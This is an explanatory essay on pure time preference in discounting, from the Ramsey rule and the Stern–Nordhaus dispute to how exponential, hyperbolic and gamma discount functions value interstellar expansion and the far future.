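# Pure time preference and how much of the far future an impatient value system wants

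## What it means to discount welfare for its date alone

Suppose a fund can save one life today or, with equal certainty, some number of lives in 1,000 years, and that all these people would have equally long and equally good lives ahead of them. Somebody who gives welfare the same weight whenever it occurs would treat one later life as equal to one life today. Somebody whose weight on welfare falls by 1% with each year of delay would need about 22,000 later lives to balance the one today. At 3% a year, it would take about ten trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

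Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it occurs later. It excludes other reasons for discounting, such as doubt about whether the welfare will occur, differences in how rich the people are, or better uses for the money in the meantime. It hardly affects a choice between this year and next, but it matters a great deal for resources that cannot yield any benefit for thousands or millions of years, most obviously other stars. An impatient party (a person, institution or value system with a high rate of pure time preference) may have almost no use for such resources, while they may make up most of what a patient party, whose rate is at or near zero, could want.

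### The weight on later welfare

A discount function, D(t), gives the weight on a unit of welfare t years away, with a weight of 1 on welfare today. The pure rate, δ, is the proportion by which that weight falls each year because of pure time preference. If δ never changes, the function is exponential:

D(t) = e^(−δt)

where e is about 2.718. Other functions fall more slowly at long range, but this one is the standard in economics. It produces these weights:

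| Years from now | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.000045 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³⁰²⁹ |

The discount depends only on the rate multiplied by the time, so 0.1% a year over 10,000 years reduces the weight of welfare exactly as much as 1% a year over 1,000 years. A rate of 0.1% takes less than a tenth off the weight of welfare a century away, but over a million years it reduces that weight to a decimal with 434 zeros between the point and the first other digit.

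The exponential function also discounts one future date against another, and the discount depends only on the number of years between them. The economist Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, points out that at 5% a year, one death 200 years from now weighs as much as 131.5 deaths 300 years from now. The philosopher Mogensen (2019), in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, calculates that 1.5% a year over 500 years gives a ratio of about 1,710 to 1. Both compound yearly, which gives slightly smaller ratios than the continuous formula.

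Discounted utilitarianism is the moral theory that puts such a function to work. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, a survey of the field, describes the calculation. Add up the welfare of everyone alive at a given time, multiply the total by the weight for that time, and then sum over all times:

V = ∫ D(t) · W(t) dt

Here W(t) is everyone's welfare at time t, and V is the value of the whole outcome. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the largest V. The formula does not require impatience, since the theory is ordinary utilitarianism if D(t) equals 1 at every date.

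Greaves notes that the standard discussion takes the size of the population as given. Using the same sum of welfare to compare futures with different numbers of people also means accepting total utilitarianism, the view that extra people with good lives make an outcome better in proportion to their number. This assumption matters more for settling other star systems than for most public policy, because a decision about settlement nearly always affects how many people there will be.

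### The Ramsey rule

The discount rates in government manuals and climate models are mostly larger than anybody's δ, because they apply to goods and money, and there are reasons to discount goods that have nothing to do with impatience. A formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey sorts some of them out:

r = δ + ηg

The left side, r, is the yearly rate at which to discount an extra unit of consumption. The pure rate is δ, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. Somebody twice as rich gets half as much welfare from an extra unit if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

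The rule follows from discounted utilitarianism. An extra unit of consumption at time t contributes the welfare it produces for whoever consumes it, multiplied by D(t). As t increases, D(t) falls at the rate δ. People also grow richer at the rate g, so the welfare from an extra unit falls at the rate ηg. These two rates add up to r, so a small investment paid for out of present consumption raises total value only if its yearly return exceeds r.

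The best-known example comes from the Stern Review, the report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. It used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and expected growth of 1.3% a year, so r = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. Nearly all of that rate comes from the expectation that later people will be richer. Someone with no pure time preference would still discount later people's consumption at 1.3%, because an extra unit would do them less good.

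The economist William Nordhaus, Stern's main critic on this point, instead starts from quantities that economists can observe. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he takes a return on capital of about 5% and growth of about 2%, and asks which values of δ and η fit them. If η is 1, δ must be 3%, but if η is 2.5, δ must be zero, so the same return is compatible with considerable impatience or none.

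Nordhaus then tested this in DICE, a model of the economy and climate that computes the best path of emissions. That year's version used a pure rate that fell from 3% to about 1% over 300 years, and it gave a best carbon price for 2005 of about $17 per ton. Changing only δ, to Stern's 0.1%, raised the price to $159. When he also raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed returns, the price fell to about $20. So for a decision about the next century or so, a nearly patient planner and a fairly impatient one can recommend much the same policy.

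Discounting for growth and discounting for date alone cannot keep agreeing for a million years. The growth term, ηg, discounts heavily only while people keep getting richer, and growth of 1.3% a year for a million years would multiply each person's consumption by a number with more than 5,600 digits, which no economy could achieve. The growth rate g must eventually fall towards zero, and ηg with it, whereas a constant δ keeps compounding indefinitely.

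### Extinction risk and returns on investment

People usually quote a rate of 1.5% for Nordhaus (the figure that Mogensen gives, which is lower than the starting rate in the 2006 draft) and 0.1% for Stern, but the two rates measure different things. Nordhaus defines his parameter as the weight on the welfare of future generations relative to the present one. Stern rejected any such discount, so his pure rate is zero in the strict sense. As both Greaves and Mogensen observe, he used 0.1% for the yearly chance that humanity will go extinct.

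The confusion comes partly from notation. The economist Dasgupta (2006) called the Review's δ a "time/risk discount rate", and the philosopher Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, remarks that the symbol sometimes covers both a bias towards the near future and the risk of a global catastrophe.

Stern's discount for extinction risk is easy to confuse with pure time preference because the arithmetic is the same. A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, which match the figures in the first column of the table. But if the later benefit is certain to arrive, Stern's discount disappears and the discount for pure time preference remains. The extinction risk is also an estimate, which may be wrong or may change. Cowen points out that beyond some horizon risk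 may not increase much, but "the time clock keeps ticking". A party that discounts only for extinction also has good reason to make extinction less likely, since each reduction in the risk means it discounts future welfare less.

Returns on investment give even a perfectly patient person another reason to prefer money now. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the present value of $1 million in 100 years as about $52,000 at a rate of 3%, and about $3,000 at 6%. A patient trustee who could earn a safe 3% would refuse to pay more than $52,000 today for that million, because $52,000 in the bank would grow to the same sum by then. The trustee cares about the later beneficiaries as much as about anyone alive and is only looking for the cheapest way to provide for them. Welfare itself has no such rate of return because, as Cowen points out, we can invest dollars and real resources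 but not utility.

Under ideal conditions the return on capital equals the Ramsey rate, but in practice they often differ. When they do, according to Greaves, discounting at the Ramsey rate shows whether a project is better than consuming the money now, and discounting at the return on capital shows whether some other project would be better still.

Official discount rates combine several of these reasons. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the British Treasury's rate for projects of up to 30 years as 3.5%, and UK government guidance written after the Stern Review puts the pure time preference part at 0.5%. Treating the full 3.5% as the rate at which Britain discounts the welfare of future people for its date alone would overstate that rate sevenfold.

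### Whose welfare the discount applies to

In an example from *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, a researcher offers you one cookie now or two tomorrow. If you take the one, it may be only because you suspect that the researcher is lying about tomorrow, which is a discount for risk. Pure time preference is whatever preference for the earlier cookie remains after you set aside all such reasons.

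An individual of this kind applies D(t) to their own consumption over a few decades. A moral theory such as discounted utilitarianism applies D(t) to everybody's welfare, including that of people nobody alive will ever meet. The first attitude does not lead to the second. Unborn great-great-grandchildren, as Cowen says, "are not sitting around, waiting impatiently", so they have no impatience for a theory to take into account. Tarsney notes that many academics who write about public policy favour a pure rate of zero, and doubts that all of them are exceptionally prudent in private life. There is an old dispute about whether a moral theory may discount at all, with some holding that a date cannot matter morally and others that some partiality towards nearer generations is permissible.

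The second kind of discounting matters more for distant stars. A mortal person who cares only about their own consumption places no value on the year one million, whatever their δ, but a state, a foundation or a moral theory can give weight to that year, and its pure rate determines how much.

### Limits in time and limits in quantity

A party's demand is bounded in time when resources that arrive after some date add almost nothing to what it can achieve by its own values. To estimate that date, suppose the pure rate δ is constant and the party receives the same amount of welfare every year forever. The share of total discounted value that comes after year T is then e^(−δT). At δ = 3%, half of the value comes within 23 years and 99% within 154. At 1%, these periods are 69 and 461 years, and at 0.1% they are 693 and about 4,600. The discount depends on when the welfare occurs, not when the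 resource is acquired, so a star that somebody acquires today and uses for a billion years is almost entirely a late benefit.

Nordhaus illustrates the effect of the discount rate with a 10% chance that a climate quirk will permanently reduce income by 0.01% from the year 2200. With conventional discounting, removing this risk is worth 0.0002% of current income, or about 0.0000003% if the loss would begin only in 2400. With the Stern Review's rate, it is worth almost 2% of income, about $1 trillion, and nearly the same for either date. Most of the gap between the two valuations comes from δ. Growth contributes little because both models assume that a given percentage loss reduces people's welfare by the same amount however rich they are.

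Diminishing returns also limit demand, but by quantity rather than date. Someone who wants one pleasant planet to live on and has little use for a second would gain almost nothing from doubling their resources, at any date. If they are also patient, they want that planet in the year one million as much as they want it now. The value a party gets from having resources x at time t is D(t) · v(x), where D(t) is the discount factor and v(x) is the value of that amount when it arrives. Time preference makes D(t) shrink as t increases, while diminishing returns make v(x) level off as x increases.

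A linear valuer is a party for whom v(x) is proportional to x, so twice the resources at a given date are always worth twice as much. If it discounts welfare at a constant pure rate of 1% a year, it would take every resource available this century, but it would not necessarily compete for every star within reach. It would demand about 10⁴³⁴³ units of welfare in a million years to give up one unit today, so unless the amount available by then has grown on that scale, it would give up almost nothing now to get it.

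## Why exponential discounting outweighs expansion into space

At a pure time preference rate of 1% a year, resources would have to multiply by about 10⁴³⁴³ for the year one million to count as much as this one. Expansion into space can't achieve this, because nobody can spread outward from the Sun faster than light. The space within reach therefore grows much more slowly than exponential discounting shrinks the value of what is in it.

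The argument has three premises:

1. The volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time.
2. There is a limit to how much welfare a given volume of space can produce each year.
3. The weight on welfare falls by a constant proportion each year.

If all three are true, the discounted value of the whole future is finite and nearly all of it comes early. PhilGoetz (2011) made a version of this argument in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. A commenter, Manfred, condensed it to a few lines and argued that welfare is limited because any region of space has a maximum entropy, and therefore probably a maximum amount of information it can hold.

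### Cubic growth against exponential decay

A civilisation that expands in all directions at speed v has, after t years, reached everything in a sphere of volume (4/3)π(vt)³, so doubling the time gives it eight times the space. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) includes the same cubic term, with a correction for the expansion of the universe, which makes each later year of travel cover less ground. Stars also thin out above and below the disc of the Milky Way, and there are few between galaxies. Cubic growth is therefore an upper limit on how fast resources would grow.

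At a pure rate of 1%, cubic growth in volume outpaces discounting at first. Between year 100 and year 200, the volume grows eightfold and the weight on welfare falls to 37% of its earlier level, so the discounted value of a year's welfare nearly triples. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000, the volume again grows eightfold, but the weight falls by a factor of 22,000.

A volume proportional to t³ grows at a rate of 3/t per year, which is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.3% in year 1,000. The discount rate δ stays constant. Discounted value therefore rises until t = 3/δ, when the two rates are equal, and falls afterwards.

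The total, leaving out the constants for speed and star density, is

∫ t³ e^(−δt) dt = 6/δ⁴

from now to infinity. Integrating by parts three times lowers the power of t by one each time and brings out the factors 3/δ, 2/δ and 1/δ. The exponential that remains contributes another 1/δ. The share of the total that arrives by year T is

1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = δT

This share reaches one half at x = 3.67, 95% at x = 7.75 and 99% at x = 10.05, which gives these dates:

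| Pure rate per year | Peak year | Half the value by | 95% by | 99% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 122 | 258 | 335 |
| 1% | 300 | 367 | 775 | 1,005 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,670 | 7,750 | 10,050 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 3.7 million | 7.8 million | 10 million |
| 0.0000001% | 3 billion | 3.7 billion | 7.8 billion | 10 billion |

Without expansion, a party with a 1% annual discount rate would get 99% of its value within 461 years. Light-speed expansion in every direction extends that to only about 1,005 years. Faster growth would not help much either. If resources grew with the tenth power of time, their discounted value would still peak at 10/δ, where δ is the discount rate, which is year 1,000 at 1%.

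For half the value to arrive more than a billion years from now, δ would have to be below about 0.0000004% a year. The 0.1% that Stern used for extinction risk is about 270,000 times higher. If that 0.1% were a rate of pure time preference, the share of value after the first billion years would be about 10 to the power of −434,000. The philosopher Beckstead wrote that a constant rate of, say, 5% on benefits millions of years away would make helping future generations "substantially less important". This is an understatement, because at 5% even a civilisation expanding at light speed would get 99% of its value within about 200 years.

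*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that advanced civilisations might gather resources and then lie dormant until the universe is colder, because the minimum energy needed for computing falls with temperature. It estimates that waiting about 1.4 trillion years would multiply the amount of computation they could do by 10³⁰. That gain justifies the wait only if δ is below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ (0.000000005%) a year. Other researchers have since disputed the physics, but the example shows how little a huge multiplier helps against a long enough delay. Multiplying the reward by a million extends the longest acceptable wait by only about 14/δ years.

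### The LessWrong calculation and its errors

PhilGoetz treated the Milky Way as a flat disc of 100 billion stars, densest in the middle, and imagined a civilisation expanding from the centre at light speed. The number of stars within reach then grows with the square of time, at first as roughly 120t². He based the discount rate on the return on investment, which he assumed doubles money every ten years, or about 6.9% a year. On these assumptions, he calculated that the first ten years contain about 97% of all discounted value and concluded that anyone who discounts in this way "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet".

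PhilGoetz's 97% is the share of the value that remains after year ten, which he mistook for the share before it. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly recalculated the integral and found that the first ten years contain 3.3% of the value. PhilGoetz did not accept this, but it is correct. The right formula puts 95% of the value within about 91 years, so the value does come early, as he claimed, but over about a century rather than a decade.

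His own numbers contradict his conclusion about staying on one planet. The corrected total is about 720,000 times what one star provides in a year. A single star, used forever and discounted at the same rate, provides 14.4 times that yearly amount. Expansion would be worth about 50,000 times as much as the home star, so even someone who cares very little about anything after the first century would have a good reason to consider it.

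Other commenters objected to the discount rate. PhilGoetz took it from investment returns, which give even a patient person a reason to discount money. Steve_Rayhawk pointed out that this reason lasts only as long as the opportunity to invest does. Paul Christiano added that physics rules out exponential interest forever, a point the argument itself relies on. The argument therefore applies only to parties with a rate of pure time preference above zero, and market returns do not show that anyone has one.

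Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, objected to the title. He replied that rational agents can care about whatever they want, so rationality alone does not commit anyone to discounting the future. Several people suggested discount functions that fall more slowly, such as hyperbolic ones, but PhilGoetz rejected these as inconsistent. These objections do not affect the mathematics for a party that discounts welfare at a constant rate.

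### Which stars an impatient party would want

Value that arrives early can still be large. An impatient party should care more about expansion the faster it can travel, because it can then reach more stars before the discount makes their value negligible.

The following estimate is original to this report. Suppose a linear valuer with a constant pure rate δ already uses the Sun's entire output. It starts expanding today in all directions at a constant speed v, without using any resources to do so. Stars are spread evenly through space, with n per cubic light-year. Once reached, each star provides as much welfare per year as the Sun does, forever.

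A star r light-years away provides nothing for r/v years and then the same as the Sun. Its discounted value is therefore e^(−δr/v) times the Sun's. There are 4πr²n stars per light-year of distance at radius r, so all the stars together are worth

∫ 4πr²n · e^(−δr/v) dr = 8πn(v/δ)³

times as much as the Sun, with v measured in light-years per year.

The density n is about 0.004. That is the amount of starlight, in Suns per cubic light-year, implied by the figures in a study of the limits to energy growth, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. A rougher source, Alpini (2017), in *Limiting Factors*, counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years, which works out at 0.0036 stars per cubic light-year. With n = 0.004, the other stars are worth this many times the Sun's resources:

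| Speed of expansion | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 100 million | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| A tenth of light speed | 100,000 | 100 | 3.7 |
| A hundredth of light speed | 100 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

Speed matters so much because the formula cubes it. Expanding ten times slower reduces the value of the other stars by a factor of 1,000, exactly as much as a discount rate ten times higher would. At a discount rate of 1%, the other stars together are worth as much as the Sun if expansion moves at about 2% of light speed.

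Even if the party expands at light speed, with δ at 1%, 95% of the value of expansion comes from within 630 light-years. That region contains about four million stars, less than 0.01% of those in the Milky Way. A star near the galactic centre, some 26,000 light-years away, would be worth about 10⁻¹¹³ times as much as the Sun. At a tenth of light speed, 95% of the value comes from within 63 light-years, a region of about 4,000 stars.

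Even spacing of stars is a reasonable assumption out to a few hundred light-years, but not over much longer distances or very short ones. The figure of 100 million is too high because it depends on stars thousands of light-years away in every direction, and the galactic disc is only about 1,000 light-years thick. The figure of 0.1 is too high because about four-fifths of it comes from imaginary stars closer than the nearest real one, which is just over four light-years away. Without those imaginary stars, expansion at a hundredth of light speed adds only about 2% to what the Sun provides.

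Delay reduces every figure in the table by the ordinary discount. At 1%, a century of preparation lowers the 100,000 to 37,000, and about 1,150 years lowers it to 1. Stopping at each star to build new spacecraft reduces the average speed and so lowers the figures further. The resources needed for the spacecraft may matter less. Sandberg and colleagues cite their earlier conclusion that one solar system's resources could launch colonising probes to effectively every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe. If anything close to that is possible, a benefit of 100,000 Suns, or even 100, would easily exceed the resources needed to reach the nearest few thousand stars.

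An impatient linear valuer strongly wants fast expansion to nearby stars but places almost no value on slow expansion or distant stars. Gottlieb, writing in *Space Policy*, includes people's tendency to discount steeply between generations among the impediments to colonising space. He has a strong case with present technology. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that delay would make the star worth about 10⁻³²⁶ of the Sun. But if spacecraft could approach the speed of light, the same impatience would be a reason to expand quickly.

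### When growth outpaces the discount

A cubic curve describes a civilisation that already uses everything in its territory and grows only by adding territory. Ours uses very little of what it has. Nachtrieb and Smith put world energy production at 633 exajoules a year and the Sun's output at about 20 trillion times as much. We can therefore grow exponentially for a long time without leaving the solar system.

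While total welfare grows faster than the pure discount rate δ, later years carry more discounted value than earlier ones. Suppose welfare grows at 3% a year for 1,000 years and then ceases. At a pure rate of 1%, 86% of the total discounted value falls in the last century, whereas at 5% the same share falls in the first. Two people with fairly similar rates would therefore disagree about whether to prioritize the first century or the last. If growth above δ never stopped, the total would be infinite, and the present would be a negligible share of it.

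This exception requires total welfare to grow fast enough to offset discounting, which growth in income per person does not necessarily achieve. If η is 1 in the Ramsey rule, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so steady exponential growth in consumption raises welfare only linearly. Discounting at any constant rate δ above zero eventually outweighs linear growth. The exception therefore needs either a growing number of people with good lives or a linear valuer.

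The speed of light also sets a date by which this growth must slow. For resources to keep growing at a constant rate r, the edge of a civilisation's territory has to move outward faster and faster. A sphere's volume grows at three times the proportional rate of its radius, so the edge must move r/3 times the radius each year, and it reaches the speed of light when the radius is 3/r light-years. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) summarises 2002 work by McInnes, who called this the "light cage limit" and supposed that a civilisation would respond either by collapsing or by agreeing to check its growth. A civilisation could also keep expanding at light speed, with its growth rate falling a little each year.

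Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if demand for energy grows at 1% a year, the limit would arrive after about 4,360 years, at a radius of 300 light-years. At 3%, it would arrive after about 1,340 years, at a radius of 100 light-years. They intend these figures only to show what constant growth would imply, and they list several reasons why growth may slow much sooner.

In the 3% case, a linear valuer with a pure rate of 1% assigns each of the first 1,340 years 2% more discounted value than the year before, and by the end a year counts for about 460 billion times as much as the present one. After that, growth comes only from light-speed expansion. That growth falls below 1% when the radius reaches 300 light-years, around year 1,540, and discounted value declines from then on. About 95% of the total arrives by year 2,020. The exception therefore moves the party's horizon from 775 years to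 about 2,000, which still leaves it with no use for the year one million, but greatly increases what it would give up today for those later centuries.

Faster growth even brings the horizon closer, because a civilisation runs out of room for exponential growth sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith also consider growth of 15% a year, which they take from the recent growth in electricity demand from AI data centres. Growth at that rate would reach the light-speed limit after about 240 years, and a party with a 1% pure rate would place the most value on a date around year 520.

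All these dates assume that present physics is right. In the replies to *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, Christiano asks how confident anybody can be that faster-than-light travel is impossible, or that there is a fundamental limit on what fits into a region of space. Even small doubts matter to a party that maximises expected value. If the party gives even a one-in-a-trillion chance to growth that stays above δ forever, the expected value of the future is infinite, and that chance dominates every decision.

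I think this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that discounting will keep the far future from swamping the present. Carl Shulman, another commenter, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the general point that people propose discounting so that cost-benefit analysis will not demand huge sacrifices for future people, and that uncertainty about growth defeats this purpose. Shulman adds that the possibility of endless growth does not motivate him without limit, and he thinks that discounting misrepresents his limited concern for distant people. But the problem raises the value of distant stars less than it may appear to. If new physics allowed people to create new universes, for example, they would presumably have little need of distant stars. Faster-than-light travel would make those stars more valuable, since a 1% chance of reaching any star within a century would make each of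 them worth about 0.4% as much as the Sun to a party with a 1% discount rate.

### Bostrom's remark on mild discounting

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each second of delay in colonising the Virgo supercluster, which contains the Milky Way, loses an enormous number of potential lives. He also argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters even more than speed. He remarked that his conclusion would survive some time-discounting, but whether it does depends on how steep the discounting is.

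Bostrom assumed about 10¹³ stars in the supercluster. According to *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), the speed of light means that using up the resources of the Virgo cluster, near the supercluster's centre, would take at least 60 million years. Suppose for simplicity that all 10¹³ stars become available at that date and that each is worth as much as the Sun. At a pure discount rate of 0.000001% a year, they keep more than half of their undiscounted value. At 0.00001%, they are worth 25 billion Suns. At 0.00005%, they are worth about as much as the Sun alone, and at 0.0001%, about a ten-trillionth of the Sun's value. Bostrom's remark is true of the supercluster as a whole only for rates thousands of times lower than those economists argue about.

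It holds up better for the claim that delay loses a lot of value. Delaying the whole expansion by a year reduces its discounted value by the proportion δ. For a linear valuer with a 1% rate and light-speed spacecraft, that is 1% of 100,000 Suns, or about 1,000 times the value of everything the Sun could ever provide. This valuer would agree with Bostrom that delay is a disaster, but with a few million nearby stars in mind rather than his ten trillion. At a hundredth of light speed, the same delay would lose about 0.02% of the Sun's value, or roughly a week of the Sun's output today.

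## Discount functions that leave the far future valuable

A party that discounts welfare at a constant 1% a year places almost no value on welfare in the year one million, however quickly its civilisation spreads. If the rate instead declines over time, or if the party is unsure what its rate should be, the far future can keep most of its value.

### A test for any discount function

Write R(t) for the value that all the resources within reach would produce in year t, before any discounting. The party's total is then

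V = ∫ D(t) · R(t) dt

If this total is finite, 99% of it arrives by some date, and the party's demand is bounded in time. If the total is infinite, any finite period contains a negligible share of it. Demand is therefore bounded only if D(t) falls faster than R(t) rises, with a small margin to keep the sum over infinitely many later years finite.

Power laws, which eventually fall in proportion to t^(−k), show how large that margin must be. For a linear valuer in a civilisation that expands at a constant speed, R(t) grows as t³, so a year's discounted value is proportional to t^(3−k). If k is 3, every year is worth the same. If k is 3.5, each year is worth less than the one before, but the total value accumulated by time t still doubles whenever t quadruples. The total is finite only if k is above 4. On a single planet, where R(t) stays constant, k only has to be above 1.

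A power-law discount function has a discount rate of about k/t a year, while reachable resources grow at a rate of 3/t a year. Both rates fall in proportion to 1/t, so whichever is larger stays larger.

The best-known alternative to exponential discounting is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to describe how people and animals choose between rewards. Its simplest form, 1/(1 + at), is a power law with k = 1 and fails the test even on one planet. Jamison and Jamison point out in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures* that, under this function, a tiny permanent loss starting at some remote date outweighs any finite improvement in every year before it. They prefer the function (1 + rt)^(−2) for public projects. At r = 2%, it values one unit of welfare a year forever at 50 units today, the same as exponential discounting at 2%. But the years after year 1,000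 contribute nearly 5% of that value under their function, compared with only two billionths under exponential discounting.

| Discount function | Weight in year 1,000 | Weight in year one million | Bounded on one planet? | Bounded under cubic growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−0.01t) | 0.000045 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | Yes | Yes |
| (1 + 0.01t)^(−5) | 0.000006 | 10⁻²⁰ | Yes | Yes |
| (1 + 0.01t)^(−2) | 0.008 | 10⁻⁸ | Yes | No |
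| 1/(1 + 0.01t) | 0.09 | 0.0001 | No | No |
| 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.01t) | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | No |

The last function levels off above zero, and the philosopher Lloyd has made a moral case for a weight that never reaches zero. A party with this function would require ten units of welfare in the year one million in exchange for one unit today. It would also require ten in the year one billion, so it shows no impatience when choosing between two remote dates.

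A function can pass the test and still give a party a long horizon. With (1 + 0.01t)^(−5) and cubic growth, it takes about 40,000 years for 99% of the value to arrive, compared with 1,005 years for the exponential function that starts at a similar or lower discount rate.

The real future may be finite, since stars burn out and the expansion of the universe carries most galaxies out of reach. In that case, a function that fails the test puts most of the value towards the end, whenever that comes. With a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01t) and a billion years of cubic growth, seven-eighths of the value falls in the second half.

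Diminishing returns make the test easier to pass, because R(t) measures the value of resources, not their quantity. If value grows as the square root of resources, cubic growth in resources makes R(t) grow as t^1.5, so k has to be above 2.5. For a party that a single planet would satisfy, k only has to be above 1, no matter how many stars the party can reach.

### Uncertainty about the pure rate

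Somebody need not believe in a declining rate to end up with one. Suppose a person has 90% credence (degree of confidence) that the right pure rate is 1% a year and 10% credence that it is zero. If they give later welfare its expected weight, their discount function is

D(t) = 0.9 · e^(−0.01t) + 0.1

This weight is 0.43 after a century and 0.106 after 500 years, and it settles at 0.1. From year 220 onwards, most of it comes from the possibility that the rate is zero. Averaging the two rates instead would give a rate of 0.9% a year and a weight of about 10⁻³⁹⁰⁹ on the year one million. The person is equally patient in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from averaging the weights instead of the rates.

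Even a very small credence in a zero discount rate keeps the far future valuable. With a one-in-a-million credence in zero and the rest in 1% a year, the weight on future value levels off at a millionth after about 1,400 years. In any later year, the output of the ten trillion stars in Bostrom's supercluster would be worth ten million times the Sun's output this year.

Uncertainty between positive rates changes much less. Brody and Hughston (2018) explain in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* that the average of any finite number of exponential functions eventually falls at the lowest of their rates. The average is still exponential in the long run, so demand stays bounded, but the lowest rate largely determines the horizon. Under cubic growth, the total value is proportional to 1/δ⁴. With 90% credence in a rate of 1% and 10% in a rate of 0.1%, the lower rate therefore contributes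 about 1,100 times as much as the higher one, despite being nine times less likely.

If somebody spreads their credence continuously over all rates down to zero, D(t) is usually a power law. By year t, only rates below about 1/t still carry much weight, so D(t) falls roughly as fast as the credence in rates that low. Somebody who thinks every rate between zero and 1% is equally likely gives half as much credence to rates below 0.05% as to rates below 0.1%. Their weight on later welfare therefore halves whenever the time doubles, so k equals 1.

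Demand stays bounded under cubic growth only if the credence in rates below a given level falls more than sixteenfold each time that level halves. A person with 10% credence in rates below 0.1% would need less than 0.6% credence in rates below 0.05%, less than 0.04% in rates below 0.025%, and so on without end. It would be strange for someone unsure about the rate to be this certain that it isn't very low.

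### Weitzman's lowest possible rate

Economists worked out this effect for interest rates. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that planners should discount the far future at the lowest rate they consider possible. Nobody knows what return capital will earn several centuries from now, so he calculated the present value of a distant benefit at each possible rate and averaged the results. The high rates make the benefit almost worthless, so only the low rates contribute much to the average.

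*Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) gives an example in which the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The effective rate is 4% for a benefit next year, 2.8% over 30 years, 1.7% over 100 years and 1.2% over 400 years. If the two possible rates are 3% and 5%, the effective rate also starts at 4% but only falls to 3.2% over 400 years. A wider spread of possible rates makes the effective rate fall faster.

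Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied the same method to disagreement among economists. He asked economists with PhDs which real interest rate to use for the costs and benefits of projects against climate change, and received 2,160 answers. They ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean near 4% and a standard deviation near 3%. Their spread resembled a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail towards high rates. Averaging e^(−rt) over a gamma distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives

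D(t) = [1 + (σ²/μ)t]^(−μ²/σ²)

This is a power law whose exponent is the squared mean divided by the squared standard deviation, here 16/9, or about 1.8. That is high enough to bound demand on a single planet but much too low to bound it under cubic growth. In the year one million, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, whereas a constant rate of 4% would make it about 10⁻¹⁷³⁷².

The exponent also depends on how one fits the curve. Freeman and Groom used only the positive answers and a different statistical method, and found an exponent of 2.54. That is still below 4, but on a single planet it would put 99% of the value within about 1,200 years, compared with about 16,500 years for an exponent of 1.8. Both curves start at a rate of about 4%, but they diverge because the long-run weight depends on the few people who gave answers close to zero, and a smooth curve fitted to 2,160 answers can easily misrepresent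 those few.

The fitted gamma curve misrepresents some respondents, because it gives no weight to rates of zero or less, which Jamison and Jamison note that almost 2.5% of them chose. Averaging the weights implied by the raw answers would produce a much stranger discount function than a power law. A single answer of −3% among 2,160 would by itself push the average weight above 1 after about 256 years, so that later welfare counted for more than welfare today.

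*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the long-run outcome of gamma discounting as "a dictatorship of the patient", a phrase it credits to Milgrom. It defends the method as intuitive, arguing that people with high discount rates have essentially no interest in the distant future, so their opinions on it should carry less weight. This is a reasonable way to decide whose views should guide a policy for the year 3000, but it is a substantive choice, because a patient minority then decides how much everybody should sacrifice now for that year.

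Doyne Farmer and John Geanakoplos found in 2009 that the weight can fall even more slowly. They assumed that the interest rate moves up or down by a random percentage each period, with no tendency to return to a normal level. At long delays, the average discount factor then falls as t^(−1/2), where t is the delay, so multiplying the delay by 100 reduces the weight tenfold.

The exponent is one half because the chance that a random walk stays below its starting point for t steps falls as t^(−1/2). On the paths where the interest rate keeps drifting down, it gets so close to zero that discounting almost stops, and these rare paths account for nearly all of the long-run average. This exponent fails the test even on a single planet. But the result depends on the rate drifting without limit. If something kept pulling it back towards a positive level, the average would again fall exponentially.

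### What experts think the pure rate is

Weitzman's respondents gave overall discount rates, not pure rates. An economist with a pure rate of zero could have answered 4% by expecting growth of 2% and setting η at 2. The exponent of 1.8 therefore illustrates the effect of disagreement about discount rates, but it is not an estimate of how economists weigh the welfare of distant generations.

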